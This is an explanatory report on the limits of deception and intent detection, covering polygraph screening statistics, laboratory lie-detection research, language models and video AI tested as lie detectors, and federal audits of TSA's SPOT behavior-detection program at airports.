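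A simple model approximately reproduces both rows. In this model, each examinee gets a score for the strength of their suspicious reactions. Loyal employees' scores form a bell curve, and spies' scores form a second curve of the same width, centered d standard deviations higher. The difference between a random spy's score and a random loyal employee's score then has a mean of d and a standard deviation of √2. The spy scores higher with probability Φ(d/√2), where Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve below x. An AUC of 0.90 requires d/√2 = 1.28, so the curves are about 1.8 standard deviations apart.

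To catch 80 percent of spies, the threshold must be 0.84 standard deviations below the spies' average score. That is 0.97 standard deviations above the loyal employees' average, so 16.6 percent of loyal employees, or about 1,660, would fail. A threshold 2.65 standard deviations above the loyal employees' average would catch only 20 percent of spies, and about 40 loyal employees would still fail. A threshold halfway between the two would catch five spies and fail about 350 loyal employees.

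The National Research Council used this kind of model for its calculations. It warned readers not to take the exact numbers literally, but thought their orders of magnitude were sound. The second row calls for particular caution because its likelihood ratio of 51 depends on the far end of the loyal employees' curve, where only 0.4 percent of them score. By the rule of three, a tester would need to examine about 750 loyal people without a false alarm to show that the false alarm rate is that low. The typical laboratory study tested 48 people, including those who were lying.

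The first row is also optimistic. With the laboratory median of 0.86 instead of 0.90, about 2,460 loyal employees would fail in the same model, along with the eight spies.

### What it means to pass

The committee thought agencies were probably using lenient, or "friendly", thresholds because they reported low failure rates. The Defense Department reported 8,784 counterintelligence examinations, of which 290, or about 3 percent, produced significant reactions or substantive information. At the first threshold in the table, about 1,400 people would have failed. The FBI tested about 700 of its staff after one of its agents, Robert Hanssen, was exposed as a spy for Moscow, and its director said that fewer than 1 percent had unresolved results.

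With a lenient threshold, passing is only weak evidence that someone is not a spy. In the second row of the table, one in 1,245 of those who pass is a spy, compared with one in 1,000 of everyone tested. Yet the committee found that polygraph and counterintelligence officials widely believed that passing "cleared" an employee. It thought Hanssen could have taken three such tests in 15 years of spying and still done considerable damage before anyone caught him. At 20 percent sensitivity, a spy has a 51 percent chance of passing three tests in a row if the tests' errors are independent. The chance is higher if whatever hid the spy's reactions the first time does so again.

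Stephen Fienberg of Carnegie Mellon University, who chaired the committee, told reporters that national security was too important for "such a blunt instrument". According to CBS News, he also warned that overconfidence in the polygraph could lead agencies to neglect other precautions, such as periodic security reviews.

A stricter threshold also has drawbacks. An FBI security commission found that the CIA had at one point accumulated several hundred unresolved polygraph cases. The officers were in effect suspended, some for years, and the commission described a devastating effect on morale.

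### Deterrence and admissions

The committee accepted that a screening program can be useful even if the test isn't very accurate. People who believe the polygraph works may decide not to spy or not to apply for a sensitive job, and others may admit to something before the examiner records any charts. The program may also increase public confidence in security agencies. Officials told the committee about many admissions of serious crimes and security violations that background checks had missed, and the committee did not doubt these accounts.

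These admissions don't show that the test can detect lies. Psychologists sometimes use a technique called the bogus pipeline, in which they connect people to an inert machine that the subjects believe is a lie detector. The committee found no evidence that people confess more readily to a real polygraph than to a fake one. Officials at several agencies said the polygraph was far more useful than background checks, but nobody could tell whether its usefulness came from the readings or from the machine's reputation.

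Any benefit that depends on people believing the polygraph works is weakest with those who know its flaws, who are likely to include well-trained spies. The committee was also concerned that determined spies might learn countermeasures that defeat the test. It thought screening was likely to deter spying, but was struck by how little research there was on what produces that effect. An agency can't easily estimate how many people its program has discouraged from spying, since those people have no reason to come forward.

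### No second test

The committee advised that if agencies used the polygraph at all, they should treat a failed test only as a reason for detailed investigation, and never as grounds for action against an employee. Doctors similarly treat a suspicious mammogram as a reason for a biopsy.

But the committee knew of no test more accurate than the polygraph that could separate the 8 spies from the 1,598 loyal employees. An agency would have to investigate all 1,606 by ordinary means, which is slow and expensive, and a careful spy may leave little to find. The committee saw some promise in running an independent test first, to raise the proportion of spies among those who take the polygraph. However, it found no serious research on such combinations.

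Energy Department rules already forbade managers to punish anyone solely because of a polygraph result. As the committee understood it, the department's follow-up investigations almost always cleared the employee unless the examination had produced an admission. The committee asked repeatedly for the manual on how officials should weigh a failed test against other evidence. Officials first said the manual was privileged, and later that they were still writing it.

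### What happened after 2003

On October 30, 2006, four years after the committee finished its work, the Energy Department stopped using polygraphs to screen applicants and current employees without a specific cause, according to Cumming (2007), in *Polygraph Use by the Department of Energy*. This moved the program closer to investigation, where the base rate is higher and examiners may have something particular to ask about. The Congressional Research Service's *Polygraph Use by the Department of Energy* (2009) still listed both expanding polygraph screening and abolishing it among the options for Congress.

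The polygraph profession has since published more favorable figures. Its 2011 survey of 3,723 examinations found accuracy of 89 percent for tests about a single event and 85 percent for screening tests on several issues. The survey included only techniques already supported by at least two qualifying published studies. A later analysis of 138 datasets found that accuracy rose with the examinee's motivation and concluded that laboratory results apply to real cases. Both findings contradict the committee, which had found no convincing evidence that higher stakes make the test more accurate.

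Two critics, Iacono and Ben-Shakhar (2019), concluded in *Current status of forensic lie detection with the comparison question technique* that the quality of the research had changed little since 2003 and that the National Research Council's main conclusions still stood.

This dispute matters less for screening than it seems to. Suppose the profession is right and the test correctly classifies 85 percent of both spies and loyal employees. In the committee's example of 10,000 employees, it would catch eight or nine of the 10 spies and fail about 1,500 loyal people.

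### Leak hunts and AI scoring

Under Pete Hegseth, who became defense secretary in January 2025, the Pentagon has increasingly used polygraphs to look for people who talk to the press, according to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarizes reporting by MIT Technology Review. In 2026, after news stories about depleted weapons stockpiles, investigators tested roughly 50 members of the Joint Staff (Loving, *Pentagon Puts Roughly 50 Joint Staff Members Through Polygraph Tests*, 2026). Two sources said nobody failed the questions about leaking (CBS News, *Top military officials faced polygraphs over leaks of sensitive information*, 2026).

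A leak hunt is more like a criminal investigation than like routine screening, because few people had access to the information and examiners can ask about it directly. Even so, it proves little if everyone passes. If one of 50 people tested was the leaker and the error rates in the committee's table applied, about eight of the 49 innocent people would fail at the stricter threshold. The chance that all 49 would pass is about 1 in 5,000, so if nobody failed, the threshold was probably lenient, or the examiners talked through suspicious reactions until they were satisfied. At the lenient threshold, the chance that all 50 would pass, including the leaker, is 66 percent. Brian O'Neill, who worked for the CIA for 27 years, wrote that his career had made him wary of how certain polygraph results can seem (O'Neill (2026), in *The Pentagon is using polygraphs to hunt leakers*).

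The Pentagon also wants AI to score the tests. It has asked Congress for $30.3 million over five years for a program called Polygraph+ or Polygraph Next, which it would use to vet prospective employees and detect insider threats (Stanciuc (2026), in *Pentagon seeks $30.3m for an AI lie detector to vet its staff*). Part of the money would fund "standoff sensing", which measures a person's bodily reactions without attaching anything to them.

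It is less clear how much AI the Pentagon plans to use. In a statement for *Has the Pentagon given up on AI polygraph analysis of trustworthiness?* (Sternstein, 2026), the agency in charge said that its current research on modernizing the polygraph does not involve generative AI, large language models, or analysis of voices or fleeting facial expressions. The agency did not address other models, described in declassified slides, that analyze spoken and written language for signs of deception.

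The committee considered an earlier version of this idea, software that researchers at Johns Hopkins University had built to score polygraph charts. The researchers said that it performed well on criminal cases, but they did not give the committee enough detail to check. The committee expected the software to do markedly worse on new people. It wanted any new technique to pass an independent evaluation, using scorers who did not know who had been truthful and examinees whom the developers had not used to build the system.

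Current machine learning can probably extract more information from a polygraph chart than 2003 software could. But developers still have very few confirmed spies to train it on, and a nervous loyal employee may react just as a spy does. In the two-curve model, the curves would have to be about four standard deviations apart, an AUC of roughly 0.998, for a test to catch eight of the ten spies and fail only eight loyal employees.

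## Experiments on reading deception and intent from behavior

Checkpoint guards, camera systems and chatbot companies can observe only what people say and do. Psychologists have spent decades measuring how much this behavior reveals about lying, and much less time studying whether it reveals a plan to hurt someone.

### How well people spot lies

In the standard experiment, some volunteers tell the truth about an opinion or an event, and others lie. A second group watches, listens to or reads the statements and decides which are lies. Half of the statements are usually lies, so an observer who guesses is right about 50 percent of the time.

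Bond and DePaulo (2006), in *Accuracy of Deception Judgments*, combined 206 reports of experiments in which a total of 24,483 observers judged whether people were lying. In a typical experiment, 41 observers each judged 16 statements from 16 strangers, and a typical statement lasted 52 seconds. Observers judged correctly about 54 percent of the time, recognizing 47 percent of the lies and 61 percent of the truths.

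These observers detected lies with a sensitivity of 47 percent and a false positive rate of 39 percent. The likelihood ratio is about 1.2, so their suspicion barely changes the odds that someone is lying. When half of the statements were lies, about 55 percent of the statements they called lies were false. If only one traveler in 1,000 were lying, about one in 800 of the people they suspected would be a liar.

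Bond and DePaulo found no group of observers that averaged more than 73 percent accuracy, and fewer than one group in seven exceeded 60 percent. The highest scores came from small tests, where luck matters most. In 20 comparisons, experts such as police officers, judges and psychiatrists did no better than other people who judged the same statements. Across all the studies, experts were somewhat more suspicious, but after statistical adjustment they were no more accurate. The analysis left out experiments that trained observers to detect lies, so it doesn't show whether such training works.

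Observers judging whether a speaker was lying were right 50.5 percent of the time from silent video, 53 percent from sound alone, and 54 percent from both together. The silent-video result is the most relevant to detecting bad intentions with security cameras. Software may detect movements that people miss, but that helps only if liars and honest people move differently.

### Why fidgeting and averted eyes mean little

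*Why Do Lie-Catchers Fail?* (Hartwig and Bond, 2011) examined whether observers fail because they look for the wrong signs or because good signs hardly exist. Looking away is not a valid sign of lying, and fidgeting has no systematic link with it. Yet looking away was the most common answer in 51 of 58 countries when one survey asked people how liars behave. In another survey, described in BBC Science Focus' *How to actually catch a liar*, 82 percent of experts said that liars are no more likely than truth tellers to avoid eye contact.

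But people don't follow their own stated beliefs very closely. When Hartwig and Bond compared observers' verdicts with the speakers' behavior, eye contact correlated only weakly with being judged a liar (−0.15), while seeming incompetent correlated much more strongly (0.59). The signs that swayed observers largely matched the signs that actually accompany lying. Hartwig and Bond concluded that the main problem is that the signs themselves are weak, so a better list of signs would not help a guard much.

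*Cues to deception* (2003), by Bella DePaulo and colleagues, combined 1,338 estimates for 158 possible signs of lying. Many of the signs had no detectable link to lying, or only a weak one. Liars do tend to give fewer details, with a correlation of about 0.2. If half of the speakers were lying, someone who relied on this sign alone would be right about 58 percent of the time, under the usual bell-curve assumptions. *Lessons From Pinocchio* uses simulations to argue that small studies and the selective publication of positive results may have greatly inflated many of the reported effects.

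Several weak signs of deception together are more useful than one. Hartwig and Bond (2014), in *Lie Detection from Multiple Cues*, analyzed 144 groups of speakers whose signs researchers had combined in a statistical formula. They estimated that such formulas would classify about 68 percent of new statements correctly. In the two-curve model that the National Research Council used for the polygraph, this corresponds to an AUC of about 0.74.

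In the 2014 analysis, Hartwig and Bond found that lies by highly motivated people were no easier to detect than other lies. A likely explanation is that high stakes also frighten honest people. The finding is evidence against the criticism that students in a laboratory have little to lose, and that a terrorist's fear or guilt would be easier to see. However, the analysis included only 16 groups of highly motivated people, most of which were covering up a crime.

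The evidence on whether motivation makes lies easier to detect is not entirely consistent. *Cues to deception* reported clearer signs of lying when people badly wanted to succeed. Bond and DePaulo found a small effect in the same direction in experiments that varied motivation, but none when they compared different studies. They also found that motivated speakers looked less honest whether or not they were lying. On silent video, observers believed 54 percent of unmotivated speakers but 47 percent of motivated ones. Airport screening based on such impressions would tend to flag honest travelers who are afraid of missing a flight or of being singled out.

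### Lying about the past and planning harm

Almost all of these experiments are about past events, present opinions or written reviews. Detecting a planned attack is a different task, because a man walking toward his target tells no lie if nobody asks him anything. Officers at a border do ask questions, but people also lie to them to hide an affair, undeclared cigarettes or a plan to work without a visa, and a perfect lie detector would flag these people along with any attacker.

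Vrij and colleagues described *Lying About Flying* (2011) as the first experiment on detecting false intent, meaning lies about what a person plans to do. They interviewed airport passengers, some of whom lied about their upcoming trip. The liars' accounts were less plausible than the honest ones but about as detailed, so lack of detail, the best-supported sign of lying about the past, didn't distinguish them. None of these passengers was planning to hurt anyone, and researchers can't ethically recruit people who are.

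JASON, a group of scientists that advises the US government on defense, concluded in 2008 that no scientific evidence supported detecting or inferring future behavior, including intent. In the same year, a National Research Council committee reported in *Protecting Individual Privacy in the Struggle Against Terrorists* that scientists, including the committee's own members, did not agree on whether any method of reading behavior or bodily signals was ready for use against terrorism.

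The RAND Corporation, a research organization, was more hopeful in *Using Behavioral Indicators to Help Detect Potential Violent Acts* (2013). It saw some value in behavioral signs when combined with other information, such as communications and records, in a larger system. But it cautioned that methods for reading these signs in real time were less developed and that false alarms were a serious problem.

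RAND's conclusion is compatible with JASON's, because a sign too weak for screening strangers can still help investigators who already have a worrying case. Also in 2013, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programs, reviewed the use of behavioral signs at US airports. Its report, *Aviation Security*, cites four meta-analyses covering more than 400 studies, which found that people detect deception from behavior at a rate equal to chance or slightly above it.

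### Sensors and border kiosks

The US Department of Homeland Security had meanwhile developed Future Attribute Screening Technology (FAST) to detect harmful intent automatically. It used cameras and remote sensors to measure people's heart rate, breathing and eye movements as they walked through. In laboratory tests, the department told some volunteers to carry out a disruptive act and checked whether the system could pick them out. *Nature* reported in 2011 that the department put the system's accuracy at about 70 percent. If FAST had correctly cleared 70 percent of harmless people, it would have wrongly flagged about 270 million of the 907 million passengers TSA screened in 2025. FAST never became part of airport screening.

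Researchers at the University of Arizona built AVATAR, a kiosk where an animated border officer questions travelers while sensors record their voice, eyes and posture. Software combines these signals to assess whether the traveler is lying. American, Canadian and European authorities tried it. By 2018 its developers were reporting accuracy of 60 to 75 percent, and occasionally near 80 percent. No border agency has announced that it uses the kiosk routinely.

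The European Union spent about €4.5 million on iBorderCtrl, which ran from 2016 to 2019. Travelers would answer an animated officer's questions at home in front of a webcam, and software would look for signs of lying in small facial movements. In an early test on about 30 volunteers, roughly half of them lying, the software was about 75 percent accurate. With so few people, the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from the high 50s to the high 80s. The project held trials with border authorities, but the lie detector did not go into regular use.

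### Language models as lie detectors

Text is easier to collect than heart rates, and far more researchers have studied it. *A persistent accuracy ceiling in automated verbal deception detection* (Loconte, Festor et al., 2026) reviewed 25 years of software that classifies written or transcribed statements as true or false. It combined the results of 3,653 models and estimated an average accuracy of 74.4 percent when half of the statements are lies.

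That is well above the 54 percent that unaided people achieve, but close to the 70 percent or so that researchers get when they score statements by hand with a structured checklist. Loconte and colleagues suspect a ceiling of 70 to 75 percent. Newer techniques have not raised accuracy much. Language models trained specifically for the task did 3.5 percentage points better than simple statistical methods. Large language models, which researchers mostly prompted for a verdict, did about one point worse.

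If software with this accuracy worked equally well on attackers and harmless people, its likelihood ratio would be about 2.9. In the earlier example of 100 attackers among 100 million people, it would flag 74 attackers and 25.6 million harmless people.

Loconte and colleagues searched for studies in March 2025, so their analysis leaves out models released since then. Markowitz and Levine (2026) tested some newer ones in *Theory-Guided Deception Detection*. They gave 700 statements to GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Llama 3 and DeepSeek V4 Flash. The statements included hotel reviews, opinions about friends, court testimony and interviews with students who denied cheating in a trivia game. Each model judged each statement under seven theories of how liars communicate, with and without access to passages from the academic literature.

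The models were right in 54.6 percent of 39,200 judgments. The published figures imply that they flagged about 46 percent of lies and 37 percent of truths as deceptive, almost the same rates as the human observers in Bond and DePaulo's analysis. Access to the literature made no difference to the models' accuracy.

The choice of theory mostly changed how readily the models judged statements true and did little to help them tell lies from truths. Average accuracy ranged only from 51 to 59 percent across the seven theories. But the models judged 88 percent of statements true under a theory that people normally tell the truth, and only 32 percent under a theory that judges should look for checkable details. A company that rewrites its prompt and sees more flags could easily mistake the increase for better detection.

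Markowitz and Levine tested four models, but not the strongest now available, and gave them no solved examples. A stronger model might catch contradictions that these four missed, but it can't recover evidence that a short statement doesn't contain.

### Recognizing what happens on video

Software has to recognize what people in a video are doing before it can infer their intent. Princeton Engineering's *AI tools can miss the mark on police bodycam footage* describes a 2026 test of this simpler ability. The researchers collected 185 hours of public footage from police departments in three states and Washington, DC. Thirty-three students labeled short clips for whether an officer ran, handcuffed someone, drew a weapon or gave medical help.

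The researchers then tested 12 AI models on the clips. On one-minute videos, the best models got basic details right about 77 percent of the time. The worst model was right 11 percent of the time. The researchers attributed the errors to the models being trained on clear, well-lit and often staged video, whereas real bodycam footage is blurry and moves fast.

The researchers tested models including GPT 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, which are no longer the strongest, but not the specialized products that police departments buy. Better models could narrow this gap because the footage usually shows whether an officer drew a gun, and people can check the answer. Max Gonzalez Saez-Diez, one of the researchers, said that deciding who was to blame for a fight is a human problem rather than a technical one. Predicting who is about to start a fight is at least as hard as deciding who was to blame afterward.

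### Why laboratory scores may not transfer

An experiment in which half of the speakers lie makes precision look too high, and it can also produce software that handles rare cases badly. Loconte and colleagues estimated that when either lies or truths make up 90 percent of the statements, the average model is right 83.6 percent of the time. Always guessing the more common class would be right 90 percent of the time.

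The test data often resemble the training data too closely. A quarter of the reports that Loconte and colleagues reviewed used a well-known set of hotel reviews. The genuine reviews came from TripAdvisor, while paid online workers wrote the fake ones. A model can score well on such data by learning how the two groups of writers differ, without learning anything about lying. Researchers had tested only 24 percent of the models on a separate dataset, where accuracy was almost five points lower on average. Some studies found a much larger drop. Models that could detect false opinions did no better than chance on false intentions, the kind of lie closest to what security screening is meant to detect.

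After adjusting for other differences between studies, Loconte and colleagues predicted an accuracy of about 80 percent for online experiments but only 62 percent for in-person ones, although the second figure is very uncertain. Part of the gap may arise because more training data is available online. A conversation at a checkpoint is more like the in-person experiments.

Ground truth is another weak point, since only 12 percent of the reports used statements that researchers could fully verify. Some treated a court's verdict as proof of who had lied. Markowitz and Levine mention an earlier study in which language models scored nearly 80 percent on trial testimony, much better than on reviews or opinions. If the labels come from verdicts, such a score may partly measure agreement with the court about which witnesses were believable.

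### Asking better questions

Some psychologists accept that liars show few signs of lying on their own, and try to draw out more. Liars often rehearse, so an interviewer can ask something they didn't prepare for. Vrij and colleagues tested this in *Outsmarting the Liars* (2009). They separately interviewed the members of each pair about a restaurant lunch, which some pairs had eaten together and others had invented. Both groups gave matching answers to the obvious questions. When the interviewer asked them to describe or draw the restaurant's layout, the lying pairs' answers matched less well than the truthful pairs' did. By comparing the drawings, the researchers could classify up to 80 percent of people correctly.

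Other interviewers make lying more mentally demanding, for instance by asking people to tell their story in reverse order. Loconte and colleagues cite a meta-analysis in which these methods reached 71 percent accuracy, compared with 56 percent for standard interviews.

*Finding a Needle in a Haystack* (Ormerod and Dando, 2015) reports the most relevant test, in which mock passengers with false cover stories went through security at working airports among large numbers of real travelers. Officers who looked for suspicious behavior caught fewer than 5 percent of the mock passengers. Officers who asked questions to test each passenger's story during a short, friendly conversation caught 66 percent. The experiment avoids two common weaknesses of such studies because liars were rare and the officers were doing their normal jobs.

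The experiment is good evidence that questioning passengers detects deception better than watching them. But the mock passengers had a false story to defend, and an attacker traveling under his own name to a city where he has relatives could answer nearly every question truthfully. If one passenger in a million were an attacker, and officers caught 66 percent of attackers and wrongly suspected only 1 percent of other passengers, only about one suspect in 15,000 would be an attacker. Three-minute interviews with everyone TSA screened in 2025 would take about 45 million hours. The method makes more sense as a follow-up test for people who have already given specific cause for concern.

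Another argument for automation, made by Loconte and colleagues, is that software can combine many weak signs and apply the same rules to every statement, which few human judges can do. They suggest using it to pick out meaningful features of a statement, such as details an investigator could check, as well as to deliver a verdict. Checking details is closer to how people catch liars in ordinary life. Bond and DePaulo point out that people who describe discovering a lie rarely mention the liar's behavior at the time. They usually found out days, weeks or months later, from physical evidence or from somebody else.

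## Audits of behavior detection at US airports

In October 2003, TSA began testing Screening of Passengers by Observation Techniques (SPOT), a program in which officers watched airport passengers for signs of dangerous intentions. Laboratory experiments offer little support for this approach. Federal auditors examined SPOT repeatedly between 2010 and 2017, and their reports describe TSA's attempts to prove that it worked.

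### How SPOT worked

Two officers watched the line at a checkpoint and sometimes chatted with passengers. They had about 30 seconds for each person and worked from a memorized checklist of signs of stress, fear and deception, each worth a set number of points. The 2011 version had 94 signs. TSA kept the list secret, but GAO mentions that a later version covered how a person swallows and how wide open their eyes are.

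If both officers agreed that a passenger's points exceeded a threshold, they took the passenger aside, along with any companions. According to GAO, the officers could have noticed different signs. A screener patted the passenger down and searched their bags while the officers made conversation and looked for further signs. This took 13 minutes on average. If the passenger's points passed a higher threshold, or if the search found something like a forged passport, the officers called the police. The police could question, release or arrest the passenger, or decline to come.

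The procedure resembles a screen with a follow-up test, but points from the first stage also counted toward the second threshold. A passenger who scored points for being afraid of flying still had them in the interview, where being searched could easily add more. The search was a separate test, but only for forbidden objects and false papers.

TSA partly modeled SPOT on the methods of the Israeli airline El Al, but El Al has no point system, and its officers interview every passenger for as long as they like. El Al boarded about 3.6 million passengers in 2008, while Southwest Airlines alone flew about 102 million. TSA adopted El Al's practice of watching passengers, which takes less time, and mostly reserved interviews for people its officers already suspected.

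TSA placed 644 officers from its SPOT program at 42 airports between November 2006 and June 2007. By fiscal year 2012, according to GAO, the program had about 3,000 officers at 176 airports and had spent about $900 million since 2007. New officers received four days of classroom training and three days of on-the-job training.

### The 2010 audit

The first audit's main finding was that TSA had deployed SPOT nationwide without first establishing that it worked. TSA replied that no comparable program anywhere had ever been rigorously scientifically validated. According to GAO, TSA also said it had acted on the research available at the time, in response to threats such as suicide bombers. Officials had used their professional judgment to decide how many points each sign was worth.

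Some of the experts whose work TSA cited were unconvinced. Paul Ekman, a psychologist known for his research on facial expressions, watched the program and reviewed its scoring. He told GAO that it was unclear whether the system could work in an airport, because nobody had done credible research on it. He said nobody knew how long an officer could watch a crowd before getting too tired to do it well. David Givens, who studies body language, said TSA had never asked him to review the signs it chose. He thought most people would struggle to look for more than nine at once.

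TSA also had trouble defining success. One official described the number of SPOT officers as a performance measure, reasoning that more officers meant more security. Another measure was the number of forbidden items found, though TSA acknowledged that passengers often carry them by mistake. An internal summary of the auditors' draft findings, *Memorandum for Director of the Departmental GAO OIG Liaison Office* (2010), notes that TSA had not analyzed the program's costs and benefits or the alternatives to it.

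The audit's most quoted numbers cover May 2004 to August 2008, when about 2 billion passengers boarded planes at SPOT airports. Officers referred about 152,000 of them for extra screening and called the police about 14,000 times, and the police made about 1,100 arrests. The largest group arrested was people suspected of being in the country illegally. TSA officials did not know whether SPOT had ever led to the arrest of a terrorist.

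GAO also looked at the travel of people allegedly involved in six terrorist plots. At least 16 of them had passed through SPOT airports, on at least 23 occasions. These occasions are weak evidence for or against SPOT. Officers did not cover every checkpoint, so they may never have seen some of these travelers. Some were flying abroad to join or train with a terrorist group, so they were not nervous about carrying out an attack on the plane.

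The numbers are also too small to distinguish a useless screen from one that was much better than chance but referred very few people. Officers referred only about one passenger in 13,000. If they had chosen people at random, the chance of referring anyone on those 23 trips would have been under 0.2 percent. If they had been 50 times better than random at spotting terrorists, the chance would still have been only about 8 percent. The trips do show that SPOT did not catch most terrorists.

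The auditors suggested studying checkpoint video of people later charged with terrorism, which would have provided some rare ground truth. According to GAO, TSA reported in 2012 that most checkpoints had too few suitably placed cameras and that the images were too poor to study behavior.

### The 2011 validation study

The Department of Homeland Security, TSA's parent department, paid a contractor to test SPOT. The study, published in April 2011, compared 23,265 passengers whom officers had referred under SPOT with 71,589 whom they were supposed to choose at random. All of them were meant to go through the same extra screening at 43 airports between December 2009 and October 2010.

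The study counted a passenger as "high-risk" if they had fraudulent documents or a serious prohibited or illegal item, or if the police arrested them. It found that SPOT was between 4 and 52 times more likely than random selection to identify a high-risk passenger, depending on which of these outcomes it used. An official told Congress that SPOT was nine times more likely to do so.

Comparing a screen with random selection is a good idea, because without a random group nobody can tell whether 1,100 arrests are more than officers would have made by stopping every thousandth passenger. But when GAO obtained the data for its 2013 audit, it found that officers had treated the randomly selected passengers differently from those selected by the screen.

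#### Arrests and verification bias

Police could arrest a passenger only if officers called them, and both groups needed the same point total before officers did so. Passengers referred under SPOT began the extra screening with enough points to have passed the first threshold, while randomly selected passengers began with few or none. The SPOT group therefore needed far fewer additional points to reach the total.

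This is verification bias, which also affects polygraph research that relies on confessions. An invented example shows how large the effect can be. Suppose behavior reveals nothing, and 1 percent of all passengers are wanted on a warrant. Officers refer 14 percent of the SPOT group to the police, roughly the real share in later years, but only 1 percent of the random group. The police check the name of everyone referred to them.

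| | SPOT group | Random group |
|---|---|---|
| Passengers | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Wanted on a warrant | 100 | 100 |
| Names the police check | 1,400 | 100 |
| Arrests | 14 | 1 |

In this example, SPOT looks 14 times better than random selection at finding wanted people, although both groups of passengers contain the same number of them. The whole difference arises because police checked names more often in the SPOT group. An evaluator could remove it by having the police check every name in both groups.

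The reasons for the real arrests fit this explanation. Every randomly selected passenger whom the police arrested had false documents or a serious prohibited or illegal item, which a search can uncover. Most arrests of SPOT passengers were for other reasons, such as outstanding warrants, suspected illegal entry, public drunkenness and disorderly conduct. An officer finds a warrant only by checking the passenger's name. Drunkenness may be what drew attention to a passenger, and being searched may make a passenger lose his temper and get arrested for it.

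GAO reports that, with arrests left out, SPOT was only "slightly" more likely than random selection to find false documents and serious prohibited or illegal items. That is hard to reconcile with a minimum ratio of four. The most impressive results are the least trustworthy however this difference is explained. The public version of the audit, which omits details that TSA considered sensitive, does not resolve it.

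The ratio of 52 may also rest on very few cases. If police arrested 0.6 percent of the SPOT group, the rate in later years, the ratio would imply about eight arrests among the 71,589 randomly selected passengers. With so few arrests, chance alone could plausibly halve or double the ratio.

#### Officers who knew the answer

The same officers selected passengers and then screened them, so they knew who had been chosen for suspicious behavior and who had been chosen at random. An officer who expects to find nothing may search less carefully. The contractor trained officers to treat everyone alike but acknowledged that it could not fully control whether they did. One of the department's outside advisers suggested having some officers select passengers and others screen them, with the same level of scrutiny for every passenger.

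Counts of forged passports and drugs do not depend on a call to the police, but this flaw still matters for them because a hidden item is counted only if someone finds it.

#### Uneven and not quite random

The contractor had wanted to draw a sample from 143 airports. TSA instead used airports whose local officials agreed to take part, and let managers choose the checkpoints and times. It started with 24 airports, added one in March 2010, and added another 18 in July, when it realized it was selecting too few passengers at random. The monthly number selected at random rose from about 2,500 in June to more than 20,000 in August.

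Of the random passengers, 61 percent came from July, August and September, compared with 33 percent of the SPOT passengers. The mix of travelers varies by season and airport. Summer crowds, for instance, include more families on vacation. Some of the gap between the groups may therefore reflect when and where officers collected the data.

Some officers did not select passengers at random. At one airport, they called out whatever number came to mind, such as "seven", and picked the seventh person in line. The contractor visited only 17 of the 43 airports to check, and made nine of those visits in the last two months of the study.

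Officials at some airports excluded certain types of passengers from the random group because they thought it unreasonable to search them. GAO describes these passengers as potentially lower-risk. Unlike the errors that favored SPOT, excluding them would have made the random group look more dangerous than the public is, and SPOT less effective by comparison.

#### What the outcomes stood in for

Terrorists were too rare to count, so the study used false papers, drugs and arrests as proxy outcomes, which are easier to measure and which evaluators hope will go along with the outcome they care about. A smuggler and a suicide bomber may both fear being caught, but the smuggler has done this before and the bomber may not expect to face any consequences. The JASON advisory group had warned in 2008 against treating success with drug smugglers and people wanted on warrants as success with terrorists.

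TSA's 2012 plan for measuring its behavior detection program included a check on whether the program's high-risk outcomes were related to terrorism. TSA had no data on this and did not expect to measure it precisely.

Even if every ratio in the study were right and applied to terrorists, SPOT would have missed nearly all of them. If a referred passenger is 52 times more likely to be high-risk than a random one, then a high-risk passenger is 52 times more likely than average to be referred. In 2011 and 2012, officers referred roughly one passenger in 15,000, so SPOT would have referred about one high-risk passenger in 290, or one in 1,700 using the official ratio of nine. A lower threshold for referral would have caught more high-risk passengers, but probably with a lower ratio.

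### The 2013 audit

GAO also analyzed the referrals of 2,199 officers at 49 airports over fiscal years 2011 and 2012 to see how they used the checklist. The average officer made 1.6 referrals for every 160 hours spent on SPOT, about a month's work. Individual rates ranged from 0 to 26. At least 76 officers had no part in any referral during the two years.

Chance could explain some of the variation in officers' referral rates, especially among those who worked few hours. But over two years of full-time work, an officer at the average rate would have made about 40 referrals, and one at the top rate more than 600. The airport where an officer worked explained more of the variation than anything else the auditors examined. Officers' age, experience, race, education and performance scores together explained only about 3 percent.

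TSA pointed out that airports have different passengers, airlines and police forces, so rates could legitimately differ, but it could not supply data for the same period to test this. It also had not tested whether two officers watching the same passenger would give the same score, and 21 of the 25 officers the auditors interviewed said some signs were open to interpretation. Even a valid sign will work less well if officers disagree about whether it is present.

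Over the two years, these airports recorded about 61,000 referrals and 8,700 calls to the police, which led to 365 arrests. More than 99 percent of the people referred were not arrested. TSA said air marshals had passed 50 to 60 referrals to other agencies to check for links to terrorism, but it could not document this number and rarely learned the outcomes. In the three examples it gave, passengers were carrying between $7,000 and $10,000 in cash, and the police let them board.

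#### Appearance instead of behavior

A vague checklist can give officers a pretext for stopping someone they already distrust. At Newark, TSA investigators concluded that one manager had directed some profiling, and TSA fired the manager. In Boston, officers complained that colleagues were choosing passengers by race or ethnicity. The department's inspector general found no sign that they had done so to meet quotas, but found evidence of "appearance profiling". Five of the 25 officers interviewed for the 2013 audit said that profiling happened at their airports. TSA's referral database did not record race, so nobody could use it to check these claims.

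GAO describes a small 2010 study of a similar program abroad. Security staff followed up more often on passengers whom officers had selected for their behavior than on passengers selected at random. The difference disappeared when the researchers compared the first group with passengers who had similar physical attributes. They concluded that profiling explained most of the program's apparent success.

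### How the department replied

The Department of Homeland Security rejected the 2013 audit's recommendation to limit funding until TSA had valid evidence. It said that police, customs officers and soldiers had watched for suspicious behavior for years, and that SPOT was one of several interdependent layers of airport security.

A police officer who sees someone acting strangely should take a closer look, but that is different from a national program that assigns 3,000 people to look for strange behavior. An imperfect layer of security can still add protection, but how much depends on how many attackers it catches that the X-ray machines and watchlists miss, and TSA had not measured this.

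TSA tried to estimate whether SPOT was worth its cost. It assumed that terrorists would cause $50 billion in damage every year, about the scale of the attacks of September 11, 2001. A program costing $200 million a year would then pay for itself if it stopped one such attack in 250. If an attack on that scale happened only once every 50 years, SPOT would have to stop one in five. Even by the validation study's highest ratio, officers would have referred only about one high-risk passenger in 290. The program could still have been worthwhile if it deterred attackers, but TSA had no measure of deterrence.

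The department also objected that most of the research the auditors relied on concerned low-stakes lies, whereas SPOT officers looked for fear and stress, and much of their work involved talking to passengers. GAO answered that some of the studies involved high stakes, such as police interviews with an accused murderer. It added that SPOT officers interviewed passengers only after selecting them, and that passengers did not have to answer. The department's distinction between fear and lying is reasonable, but many harmless travelers are also afraid or stressed.

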